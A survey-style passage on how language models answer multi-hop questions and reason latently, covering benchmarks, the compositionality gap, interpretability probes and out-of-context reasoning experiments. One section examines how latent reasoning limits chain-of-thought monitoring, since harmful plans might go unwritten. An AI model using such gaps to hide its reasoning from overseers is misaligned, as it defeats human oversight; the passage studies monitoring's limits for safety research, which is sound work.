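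Almost all of the drop came from bridge questions. On a separate development set, the model's score fell from 59.1 to 30.4 on bridge questions, but only from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions. A comparison question usually names both things to look up, whereas a bridge question names only the first, so a search for its words can miss the second document. In the Kestrel example, a search for "birthplace of the founder of Kestrel Looms" would probably find the trade register, but it could miss the obituary if the obituary doesn't mention the firm.

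Fetching more documents does not solve this. When Min and colleagues gave their model 500 paragraphs per question instead of 10, its score rose only from 38.4 to 39.1. When they added the two necessary paragraphs by hand, it rose to 53.1. A system that searches in rounds has a better chance, because it can find the founder's name first and then search for Agnes Pell. Deep research agents work this way, though the early HotpotQA systems did not.

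The same experiment shows that scores on search tests are hard to interpret. Min and colleagues' model could not combine paragraphs, so its 14-point gain came entirely from having better documents to read. A team could raise its score on such a test by improving its search engine, without making the model better at combining facts.

### The compositionality gap

A wrong answer to a multi-hop question may mean that the model lacked one of the facts or that it failed to join them. Ofir Press and colleagues proposed a measure that separates the two, called the compositionality gap. The tester asks the combined question and also asks each hop as a question of its own. For the Kestrel reply, the three questions would be "Who founded Kestrel Looms?", "Where did Agnes Pell come from?" and "Where did the founder of Kestrel Looms come from?" The gap is then:

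compositionality gap = (questions with every hop right but the combined answer wrong) ÷ (questions with every hop right)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-hop questions and also answers each hop as a separate question. It gets both hops right for 600 of the two-hop questions, but answers 180 of those 600 wrong when the hops are combined. Its compositionality gap is 180 ÷ 600, or 30%.

Suppose the model also answers 50 combined questions correctly despite getting at least one hop wrong. Its overall accuracy is then (420 + 50) ÷ 1,000, or 47%. A second model might get both hops right for 940 questions, answer 470 of those combined questions correctly, and get all the others wrong. Its accuracy would also be 47%, but its gap would be 50%. The first model's main problem is missing facts, while the second recalls nearly all the facts but often fails to combine them.

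The 50 extra correct answers would not affect the first model's gap, because the formula excludes any question where the model got a hop wrong. They would still count towards its accuracy, even though the model may have guessed them or taken a shortcut.

### Grading every hop

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, applied a similar method to recent models. They built 967 four-hop questions, each with its four sub-questions and their answers, and people spent about 300 hours checking them. MuSiQue also includes sub-questions and intermediate answers, as *ConRAG* notes, although *Omanic* describes it as lacking them. The *Omanic* prompts supply no documents, so a model must rely on what it learned in training.

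Every question includes some arithmetic. One asks about political parties in the home country of the author of the play *Candida*. The model has to find the party whose founding came a certain number of years before 1968, and that number is how many different three-person committees seven people can form. The hops are:

1. Who wrote *Candida*? Bernard Shaw.
2. What was Shaw's country of citizenship? Ireland.
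3. How many three-person committees can seven people form? 35.
4. Which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968, in 1933? Fine Gael.

The model chooses from four options, so guessing would give 25%. GPT-5.4 scored 49.2% when it answered directly and 70.8% when it wrote out its steps first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 55.4% to 73.1%, which Gu and colleagues present as the best result, although their fuller results show Claude Opus 4.1 at 77.0%. Without written steps, Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 25.7%, no better than guessing, but it reached 56.4% with them. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with written steps, falling from 62.8% to 54.6%. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores don't show the limit of what models can do.

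*Omanic* also gives a rough estimate of the compositionality gap. When models got all four sub-questions right, they answered the combined question correctly only about 60% of the time without written steps, a gap of about 40%. Writing out the steps raised accuracy by 21.9 points, which cut the gap to roughly 18%. When models got three of the four sub-questions wrong, written steps made almost no difference. This fits the idea that a chain of thought helps a model combine facts it already has but can't supply missing ones. The estimate is rough because some correct choices on both the sub-questions and the combined questions must have been lucky guesses.

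Models failed most often on the fourth hop. When GPT-5.4 was given the correct answers to earlier hops, it answered each of the first three correctly about 85% to 87% of the time, but the fourth only 66% of the time. Across models, the average error rate on the fourth hop was about 28% with correct earlier answers and 33% when each model had to use its own. Earlier mistakes therefore explain only a small part of the failures on the fourth hop.

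Gu and colleagues see this as a bottleneck in combining several intermediate facts. Another possible explanation is that their last hops are harder. The fourth hop in the *Candida* question requires knowing when several parties were founded and doing a subtraction, so some researchers would count it as two hops.

The scores also depend on how the model has to answer. When Gu and colleagues removed the answer options and required an exact match with the expected wording, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower when it wrote out its steps (14.8%) than when it didn't (20.7%). This was because the grading program often failed to find the final answer in the model's long replies, not because the model reasoned worse.

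### Right answers by the wrong route

A high score on a multi-hop test shows that a model usually answers such questions correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the model combined the facts as intended. The four options in the *Candida* question are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin, which are all Irish parties. A model that has no information about *Candida* can therefore skip the first two hops, calculate 35 and look for the party that dates from 1933.

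Removing the answer options makes such shortcuts harder. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.7% on *Omanic* with options and written steps, but 44.5% when it had to produce the exact answer. Some of that difference comes from strict grading, since a correct answer in slightly different words would fail.

Even without answer options, a model can reach the right answer through a wrong intermediate step. One question in MuSiQue is what currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died. He died in Belfast, so the answer is pound sterling. A model that wrongly placed his death in Glasgow would give the same answer and receive full marks. The error would matter if a user then asked which city's records to search for his death certificate.

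Grading the evidence as well as the answer catches some of these cases. In the ten-paragraph version of HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues' model gave exactly the right answer to 45.5% of questions, but got both the answer and the supporting sentences exactly right for only 12.0%. This standard is strict, and people met it for only 52.3% of questions.

A model can also pick the right evidence for the wrong reason. Trivedi and colleagues trained a model to identify the necessary paragraphs without seeing the question, and it scored 67.6 on HotpotQA and 92.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so those paragraphs evidently differed from the distractors in some recognizable way. On MuSiQue, the model scored 66.4 when they drew the distractors from all of Wikipedia, but zero when they used paragraphs that answered other questions in the collection.

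Asking about each hop separately, as Gu and colleagues did, has a different weakness. A model might get both Kestrel hops right and still take the shortcut from "Looms" to "Dundee" on the combined question, and a grader who saw three right answers couldn't detect the shortcut.

Changing the facts is a more direct test. If a tester replaces "Dundee" with "Perth" in the obituary, a model that relies on the two documents should change its answer, while one that guesses from "Looms" should not. MuSiQue-Full similarly removes a fact, although a model that has the missing fact in its weights could still answer correctly and be penalized for it.

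## How models join facts stored in their weights

If a model's training text included both the trade register and the obituary, the model might answer a question about where the founder of Kestrel Looms came from without being given either document. If it wrote "Dundee" straight away, any joining of the two facts would have happened in its hidden states.

### Two lookups in one pass

Most language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers. Text enters the first layer as a sequence of tokens, and each layer updates every token's hidden state. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. After the last layer, the network turns the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. One run through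 all the layers is called a forward pass.

On the simplest account of latent two-hop reasoning, the model does two lookups in one forward pass. Given "The founder of Kestrel Looms came from", the lower layers retrieve the founder's identity, Agnes Pell, and store it in a hidden state. The upper layers then use that hidden state to look up where Pell came from.

The order in which the facts are stored matters because a forward pass only moves from lower layers to higher ones. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes this problem. Suppose the founder's name is stored in layer 20 and her birthplace in layer 10. By the time the model has identified Pell, it has already passed the layer that could have supplied "Dundee". Writing the step out avoids this problem because "Agnes Pell" becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, which can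 use every layer.

Researchers look for the two lookups with the logit lens. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the calculation that normally turns the top layer's hidden state into word probabilities. This shows which word would be most probable if the network stopped at that layer. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it on a small eight-layer transformer they had trained on invented facts. By layer 5, the bridge entity had a high probability at the token for the first relation ("founder of", in the Kestrel example). Above layer 5, the probability of the final answer rose at the token for the second relation ("came from"). This is the pattern we would expect if the model did the two lookups in order.

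The logit lens shows that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. Patching is a more direct test of whether the model uses it. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces part of its internal state with the same part from a run on another prompt, and checks whether the answer changes.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, on lists such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," which the model had to continue with Ottawa. The bridge entity is Canada, which the prompt never mentions. The researchers then took the output of two attention heads (small units within a layer's attention) from a different kind of prompt, which paired universities with their countries' telephone codes. They inserted this output while the model was working on a list of cities and capitals.

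If the university in the other prompt was Swiss, for instance, the test was whether the patch made the model favour Bern. In at least 73% of cases, the capital of the other prompt's country rose into the model's top ten answers, usually from a rank in the hundreds or thousands, and in more than 40% it became the first choice. Because the other prompt's answer was a telephone code, the patch must have carried over something like the country, not just the answer. A smaller model in the same family, with two billion parameters, had only a weaker and noisier version of this mechanism.

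The account also suggests how a model can fail even though it knows both facts. According to Balesni and colleagues, *Hopping Too Late* (Biran and colleagues, 2024) found many cases in which a model identified the bridge entity but its later layers did not use it. Biran and colleagues used back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, making the bridge entity available sooner. This improved the model's answers to multi-hop questions, which suggests that some failures happen because the model finds the bridge entity too late.

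Large commercial models may use more than one method at once. According to Balesni and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal steps of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and found both two-hop mechanisms and shortcuts. A model that goes through the bridge entity can therefore also link the question directly to the answer, and both routes may contribute to the word it writes.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

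If the two-lookup account is right, the bridge entity should appear in lower layers than the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions with two to four hops, using two fairly old models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. It included only questions for which the model answered the full question and each hop correctly.

The researchers used Patchscopes, a form of patching that has the model put a hidden state into words. They inserted a hidden state from the question into a second prompt containing short descriptions, such as "Syria is a country in the Middle East", and let the model continue the text. If the continuation named the bridge entity, they counted the entity as decodable from the layer that the hidden state came from.

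In Llama 3 8B, the answer was often decodable from a lower layer than the first bridge entity, as if "Dundee" appeared before "Agnes Pell". Among questions for which both were decodable, this happened for 37.2% of two-hop, 46.0% of three-hop and 69.8% of four-hop questions.

The averages give the two-lookup account more support. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity first appeared at about layer 4.6 on average and the answer at about layer 10.1, which is the order the account predicts. The answer came first on average only on Llama 3's four-hop questions, at layer 4.2 compared with 5.6. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity came before the answer on average for every number of hops.

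Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in the upper layers then selects one. On this view, the words "Looms" and "came from" could make "Dundee" more likely before the model has identified the founder. They compare this early signal to intuition.

They also tested whether the early answer affects the final one. They corrupted hidden states at particular layers and tokens and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting the lower layers at the end of the question, where the early answer appears, lowered that probability more than corrupting them at the question's subject. The drop was much smaller in Llama 3, the stronger model. The early answer may therefore be present in Llama 3 without having much influence on what the model writes.

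An early answer could also have other explanations. Patchscopes produces noisy text from the lowest layers and can name a well-known country by accident, although the inversion on four-hop questions remained after Liu and colleagues filtered out the least relevant text. They also did not exclude questions whose subject and answer often appear together in training text, so the model may have memorized some of these pairs. Their results make it unlikely that every multi-hop answer comes from a strict sequence of lookups, but the model may still use such a sequence as one of several methods.

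### Results without shortcuts

To find out how often models join two facts, researchers have to exclude questions that a model could answer from memory or by guessing. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* introduced SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions, for this purpose. The set excludes every question whose subject and answer both appeared in any one of about 4.8 billion documents searched. For example, the Kestrel question would not qualify if "Kestrel Looms" and "Dundee" both appeared in one of those documents.

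For each model, they then left out questions it still answered correctly when "the person" replaced the name, because it could have been guessing. They also left out replies in which the model wrote down the bridge entity. Among the remaining questions whose single hops the model knew, they measured the share it answered correctly, which is 100% minus the compositionality gap.

The results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity:

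| Model | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located, while a typical year question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. The overall scores are low mainly because about 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge entity. Only 166 have a country, so the high scores on country questions come from a small sample. The 33 city questions and 58 university questions are too few for reliable results.

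The SOCRATES paper suggests that models may do better with countries because training text more often mentions facts about countries together or already combined. The paper also uses Patchscopes to examine a smaller model, Mistral 7B, which formed a recognizable hidden state for the bridge entity more often when that entity was a country than when it was a year. Some of the failures on year questions may therefore happen at the first hop, even though the model can give the year when asked for it directly.

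When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, its overall score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%, and it got almost no questions right without the steps but wrong with them. The low scores are therefore unlikely to be due to missing knowledge.

Leaving shortcuts in would have roughly tripled the models' average score, judging by a comparison set that had the same types of question but did not exclude shortcuts. The SOCRATES paper also found that, for 85% of the celebrity questions Press and colleagues had used to measure the compositionality gap, the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public training collection.

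### Teaching models invented facts

Nobody outside OpenAI can check exactly what GPT-4o was trained on, so the exclusions in SOCRATES are estimates. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. They then fine-tuned (further trained) four existing models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on these facts.

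For 450 of the chains, the training text also included a combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer, so that the models could learn how to join such facts. For the other 243 chains, the models saw only the single facts, each in 30 wordings, and Balesni and colleagues kept the combined questions for the test.

All four models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They did well on the combined questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they didn't.

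The failure doesn't seem to come from facts being stored in the wrong layers. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the models should have answered roughly half of the questions. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order in Llama 3 by training only the lower layers on facts like the marriage and only higher layers on facts like the birthplace, but the model still failed. In another attempt, they rewarded the model during training for having the bridge entity in a middle layer. It learned to do this for the chains it was trained on, but not for new ones.

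The models did better when the two facts had appeared together. Llama 3 could answer some of the combined questions without written steps if both facts were in the same training document, or if both were in the prompt among ten irrelevant chains. The training-document result is weaker evidence that the model performs two lookups, because training on one document that mentions both Russ and Showing can teach it to associate them directly. When both facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights, because attention can access both at once.

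The most informative result came from questions that joined an invented fact to a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 the invented fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They didn't teach it that Martin Odersky created Scala, because it could already know this from its original training. The combined question was who created Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but it correctly answered only about 20% of the combined questions when it didn't write out intermediate steps.

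An accuracy of 20% is modest, even after accounting for the real facts the model didn't know. But nobody had written about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, so the model could not have memorized an association between her and Odersky. Balesni and colleagues consider the result definitive evidence that language models can join two facts latently.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failures come from the two roles of the bridge entity, which links the two facts. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce the word "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the word "Hay" in the text. To join the facts in one pass, it has to start the second lookup from a hidden state suited to producing the name, which may not match the state it learned to start from. This explains why writing the name down helps, but not why the model succeeded when the second fact was real.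 They found that success surprising and left it for later work.

### Why the second fact matters more

Zhang and colleagues' experiment offers a possible explanation. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and generated 40,000 single facts from them. They then trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop combinations. They used 5% of the facts in none of the combinations, so the model learned those facts only individually.

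They then tested the model on new combinations. In the table, "seen" means that a fact had appeared in another combination during training. The last column gives results for the looped transformer, a modified design.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | 100% | 100% |
| Not seen | Seen | Partial success | 97% |
| Seen | Not seen | Near chance | 97% |
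| Not seen | Not seen | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model could join two facts even if the first had never appeared in a combination during training, but the second had to have appeared as the second half of one. If the fact about Pell's birthplace had never appeared in that position, the model would fail on the Kestrel question, however reliably it could recall each fact on its own.

To explain the successes, Zhang and colleagues patched the bridge entity, replacing its hidden state with one for the same entity from a different fact, as if the model had reached Agnes Pell through "the wife of" someone instead of "the founder of" the firm. Early in training, this usually made the model answer incorrectly. As training continued, the model came to answer correctly in most cases despite the patch, and its score on new combinations improved at the same time. It had apparently learned to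 represent each entity in much the same way, whichever fact led to it.

The failures have a different cause. When the model trains on a single fact such as "Agnes Pell came from Dundee", the lower layers retrieve "Dundee" and the upper layers only have to turn it into output. That training doesn't require the upper layers to look up the birthplace. In a two-hop question, the lower layers first have to identify Pell, which leaves the second lookup to the upper layers. They can do it only for facts that the model has been trained to use in other combinations.

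Two further tests support this explanation. For single facts, a simple linear formula predicted the final hidden state almost perfectly from the one at layer 5, which suggests that the upper layers did little more than translate it. The formula worked less well for two-hop questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained the upper layers further on the 5% of facts, presented as hidden states instead of tokens. This greatly improved the results in the two cases where the model had failed.

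The looped transformer has four layers and sends the text through them twice. Both lookups therefore use the same weights, so a fact that the model learned for the first lookup is also available for the second. For this to work, the bridge entity's hidden state has to resemble the one the model produces when it reads the entity's name. The similarity between the two was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. When a model writes out the bridge entity, this has much the same effect, because the name goes back through the lower layers.

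The looped design worked less well outside the simplest setting, though still far better than chance. On sentences generated from Wikidata, two looped models scored 79% and 74% when only the second fact had never been combined with another in training, and 66% and 62% when neither fact had.

Zhang and colleagues' results match Balesni and colleagues' more puzzling one. The fact about who created Scala is real, and it may well have appeared in combinations during Llama 3's original training, for instance in a sentence about the creator of some company's main programming language. Hay's birthplace was invented, and in the test chains it never appeared in a combination. If the same explanation applies to both experiments, Llama 3 succeeded with Scala because its upper layers had already been trained to do the second lookup. The explanation would also account for why forcing the facts into the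 right layers didn't help, since the upper layers still learned them from written names. But it rests only on a comparison between two different experiments and needs a direct test.

### How much exposure a model needs

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, studied the effect of combinations in ordinary English sentences. They wrote short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend, one enemy and details such as a birthday, university and employer, and trained small models on them from scratch. After training on biographies alone, the models answered 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Models with up to six times as many parameters did no better.

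Next, Karmim and colleagues added combined facts about half of the people to the training text, in nine different mixtures of formats. One format left out the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"), and another included it ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). They fine-tuned each model on questions about three-quarters of this exposed half and tested it on everyone else.

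The best mixture raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for the remaining exposed people. For the people who had appeared only in biographies, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% with every mixture. Accuracy on three-hop questions also stayed at about that level for everyone.

Sentences that named the bridge entity did not help by themselves. They gave 2% accuracy on the exposed people, compared with 54% for sentences that left the name out. When "Delia Crane" comes just before "Ashford", the model can predict the city from her name without working out who Halloway's friend is. So training text that states every step may do little to teach a model to answer when the intermediate steps are left out.

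The 76% figure probably overstates how well the model could join facts. The added sentences were about the same people as the test questions, so the model may already have read the answer to a question about Halloway's friend. Karmim and colleagues' other results suggest that it had. With the best mixture, the model could name a person's friend or enemy only about 60% of the time. When it knew both single facts, it answered 60% of the combined questions correctly, which is lower than its overall score. These figures may not be strictly comparable, but a model that joins two facts should do better when it knows both. Karmim and colleagues suspect that this model learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of joining facts.

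The failure on unexposed people is more convincing, but it covers only one kind of case. Everyone in the unexposed half had friends and enemies from the same half, so neither fact in a question had been used in a combination during training. Zhang and colleagues' standard model also failed when both facts were new in this way, but it had some success when only the first was. The result might therefore have been different for unexposed people with exposed friends.

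A model's ability to combine facts can also depend on which documents appear together in training. Developers usually pack several documents into each training sequence to save computing time. Prato and colleagues trained small models on the Wikipedia articles behind HotpotQA, one at a time or in groups. Each group came from the articles listed for one question, so the articles needed to answer it could appear together. Gemma 2 2B answered 64.6% of the questions correctly when trained on groups of four articles, compared with 58.6% when trained on single articles.

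Accuracy fell to 57.7% when the groups grew to ten articles, and the model garbled the content of nearly half of the articles whose titles it had recalled correctly. Grouping helped only if the model could attend to one article while reading another and the groups changed on each pass through the collection. With fixed groups, the model did slightly worse than with single articles. These models wrote out the articles they remembered before answering, so the experiment shows that grouping can improve recall and written reasoning, but not that it can improve latent reasoning.

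### Small models as a guide to large ones

In experiments on small models, researchers know every sentence the model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues can therefore be sure that a combination was new to their model, which nobody can be for GPT-4o. But a world of 2,000 entities, or one in which people have exactly one friend and one enemy, is much simpler than the web. Ordinary text mentions the same facts in many unplanned combinations, and Karmim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether this would be enough.

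GPT-4o's score of 84.5% on country questions suggests that ordinary training text sometimes gives a large model enough practice at joining facts. Many people write about the currency, language or capital of the country where somebody lives, so the model often sees countries used as bridge entities. Presumably far fewer write about the Nobel Prize winner in the year of somebody's birth. If GPT-4o depends on exposure to such combinations as the small models do, that would explain both its high scores for countries and its low ones for years, though nobody has counted the relevant combinations in its training text.

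OLMo 7B falls between the two kinds of experiment because it is a general language model with public training data. The SOCRATES study examined 557 versions of it saved during training. The study found 110 questions for which the model could state both single facts at some point and did not seem to be guessing. The model answered 13 of these combined questions correctly at some stage, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. The subject and the answer had never appeared together in any text it had been trained on up to then. This suggests that ordinary training can teach a model to join facts, although it rarely did so in this model.

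The evidence is mixed on whether larger models join facts better. On SOCRATES, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones when answering without written steps, but much better when they wrote the steps out. The mechanism for finding the country was clearer in the larger Gemma model than in the smaller one. Karmim and colleagues found no benefit from size, but their largest model had only 774 million parameters, so their result is weak evidence about models hundreds of times bigger.

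Apart from small models that researchers trained themselves, the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models scored higher on Gu and colleagues' *Omanic* when they wrote out their steps, which suggests that the problem persists. But *Omanic* allows some shortcuts, so its scores don't show how often these models join facts latently.

### What a checker loses without written steps

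Whether models can reason without writing anything down also matters for monitoring, because some developers hope to catch harmful plans by reading a model's chain of thought. If models had to write out even two-hop reasoning, they would probably have to write out a complicated plan too. Balesni and colleagues' first experiment, in which every model failed, seems to support this hope. Their later experiments weaken it, because models did better when the facts were in the prompt, and an AI agent that plans something harmful may well have the relevant facts in its prompt. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing monitoring directly, by giving agents realistic tasks while another model reads their chains of thought.

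If the model writes only "Dundee", someone checking the answer has to find out who founded the firm before looking up the founder's birthplace. For a question with four hops, the checker may have to work out three bridge entities.

Checkers can rarely look inside the model, because the logit lens and patching require hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide. Even with hidden states available, a checker who found "Agnes Pell" in one would need patching to show that the model had used the name.

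The checker can ask the model who founded Kestrel Looms, but the reply comes from a new forward pass, so it doesn't show how the model arrived at "Dundee". Even a correct reply gives little assurance that "Dundee" is right. In Liu and colleagues' counts, when Llama 3 8B answered both single hops of a two-hop question correctly, it got the combined question wrong about 41% of the time.

A wrong answer is also harder to trace to its cause when the model doesn't write out its steps. If Pell was really born in Perth, a model that answers "Dundee" may have stored the wrong founder, the wrong birthplace, or neither fact and only an association between looms and Dundee. With written steps, the checker could see which statement was false and look for the same mistake in the model's other answers about Kestrel or Pell.

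## Inferring what no training document states

In the two-hop experiments, the training text stated every fact the model needed, but a model can also learn facts that its training text only implies. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on documents that gave distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model then identified the unnamed city as Paris, although none of those documents named it.

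This is an example of out-of-context reasoning, which *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines as reaching a conclusion through non-trivial reasoning that doesn't appear in the context. Latent two-hop reasoning is another example. Treutlein and colleagues studied inductive out-of-context reasoning, in which a model infers a hidden fact from many indirect observations in its training data and then uses it in other tasks.

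### From distances to a city

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several years old. The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". Each training document stated the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another place.

One document put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney, so it lies on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from Santiago gives a second circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third distance usually identifies the right one. To make the task harder, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, and rounded the result. They trained the model on about 5,000 documents for each coded city and told it in its instructions that the codes stood for real cities, so it didn't have to infer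 that.

When asked which city a code stood for, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time. It was also asked to pick a common local food from five options. When the wrong options came from nearby countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%. The food question requires a further step, such as connecting Paris to French cooking. Balesni and colleagues' question about the creator of Scala similarly required the model to combine a newly learned fact with one it already knew.

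A model might answer "Paris" just because Paris is famous. To rule this out, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the model gave the same answer when they asked about the other codes. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the fine-tuned model with GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model beat both baselines.

The model seems to have identified the city during training, not when it answered the question. Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the observations in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that had not been fine-tuned on them, and had it answer without written steps. That model did no better than the baseline, so the fine-tuned model is unlikely to have recalled the distances and worked out the city when asked.

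### Coins, functions and hidden values

The other four tasks used less familiar kinds of hidden fact:

| Task | Example of a training document | What the model has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | City 50337 is Paris |
| Coins | Coin KLS landed heads | KLS lands heads 70% of the time |
| Functions | Function f turns 19 into 6 | f divides by 3 and rounds down |
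| Mixture of functions | −1 becomes −2, −59 becomes −60, −87 becomes −88 | Each document uses either x − 1 or 3x |
| Parity | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | X1 is 1, X2 is 0 and X3 is 0 |

In the coin task, a single document gives almost no evidence of a coin's bias, which shows only over many flips. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that it takes at least 122 flips to tell a 70% coin from an 80% one with 90% reliability. Their models saw 1,500 flips of each coin. When asked to choose between 70% and 80%, every model favoured 80%, but those trained on 80% coins favoured it more strongly than those trained on 70% coins. From this difference alone, the researchers could tell which coins 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had seen, so the models had learned about the bias even when their answers were wrong.

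In the functions task, GPT-3.5 learned 19 functions with random names and could correctly define most of the simple ones. In a separate run, it even defined x + 883 correctly. It struggled with functions that combine multiplication and addition, such as 3x + 2, and some of its failures were hard to explain. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define x + 5, often writing x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. Treutlein and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including chance.

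In the mixture task, the model had no name to attach the hidden fact to. GPT-3.5 did poorly at picking the right two functions out of five, though better than the baseline. In the parity task, it gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave it (they left out the functions task to save money). One sentence in the paper's appendix reverses this result, apparently by mistake. On three of the tasks, the two models predicted the training data equally well, so GPT-4 was better at using what it had learned. Larger models may be better at this kind of inference, but the two models could also differ in ways other than size.

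### A new name for an old concept

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They fine-tuned it on the same kinds of cities and functions by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. When they put the add-on in a single layer, it moved the model's hidden states along nearly the same line, whatever the text was about.

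This suggested that a simpler method might work, so the researchers replaced the add-on with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the hidden state wherever a code name appeared. After training, these vectors worked at least as well as the add-on.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, which it uses to answer questions about Tokyo's country, food and so on. They suggest that fine-tuning finds a vector that steers the code name towards this representation, which also makes the rest of the model's knowledge of Tokyo available. If so, the model only needs to connect a new name to a concept it already has, rather than build a representation of the city from the distances.

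However, the trained vectors did not simply replace the code name with the real name. They looked very different from the vector that would turn the code name's hidden state into the real name's, and repeated training runs produced different vectors. The training method also affected whether the model could make the inference. When Wang and colleagues put add-ons in every layer, the model almost completely failed the tests on cities and functions, probably because it fitted the training examples too closely. Two developers could therefore train the same model on the same documents and get different results.

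If this hypothesis is right, a model should infer a famous city more easily than an obscure one, and perhaps find it very hard to infer something for which it has no concept. An early finding by Treutlein and colleagues fits the first prediction. GPT-3.5 identified a hidden Ankara as Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers therefore chose five large, well-known cities, so the 56% success rate probably overstates how well the model would do on ordinary places.

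### Recognizing a chatbot by its behaviour

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model can use facts from its training to explain something it sees later. They used three fictitious chatbots, two of which came from earlier work by Berglund and colleagues. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of the chatbots' replies.

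They then showed each model a conversation in which its own replies matched the behavior of one of the chatbots, and asked for its name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o gave its name as Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It had done so 49% of the time without any conversation, so the German replies explain only part of that rate. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of words starting with vowels made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

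Even the success with Pangolin may not have required an inference. Imran and colleagues point out that training could have created a direct association between German text and the word "Pangolin". They suggest asking which chatbot would not have written the replies, because an association alone wouldn't provide the answer.

In a second experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more vowel-initial words. The version that had already learned the descriptions used such words half the time after four rounds, while a version without the descriptions needed all seven to reach that level. The version with the descriptions also gave its name as Axolotl more often than before during the first five rounds, but less often after that. A document that only describes a behaviour may therefore make it easier to train a model to behave that way.

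### True observations and false conclusions

In chaining, as in the reply about Kestrel's founder, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* tests this kind of inference by training models on statements such as a < b and b < c and then asking about a < c. The models mostly did better than chance but were not consistent. Because the premises determine the answer, the models' errors came from recalling or combining them incorrectly.

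Coin flips can't establish a coin's bias with certainty. A fair coin could land heads in 1,200 of 1,500 flips, but this is so unlikely that bias is a far better explanation. Similarly, the functions task used inputs from −99 to 98. If every output fits x + 5, it also fits a function that adds 5 to inputs up to 98 and 6 to larger ones. The model has to choose the most plausible explanation, which may be wrong.

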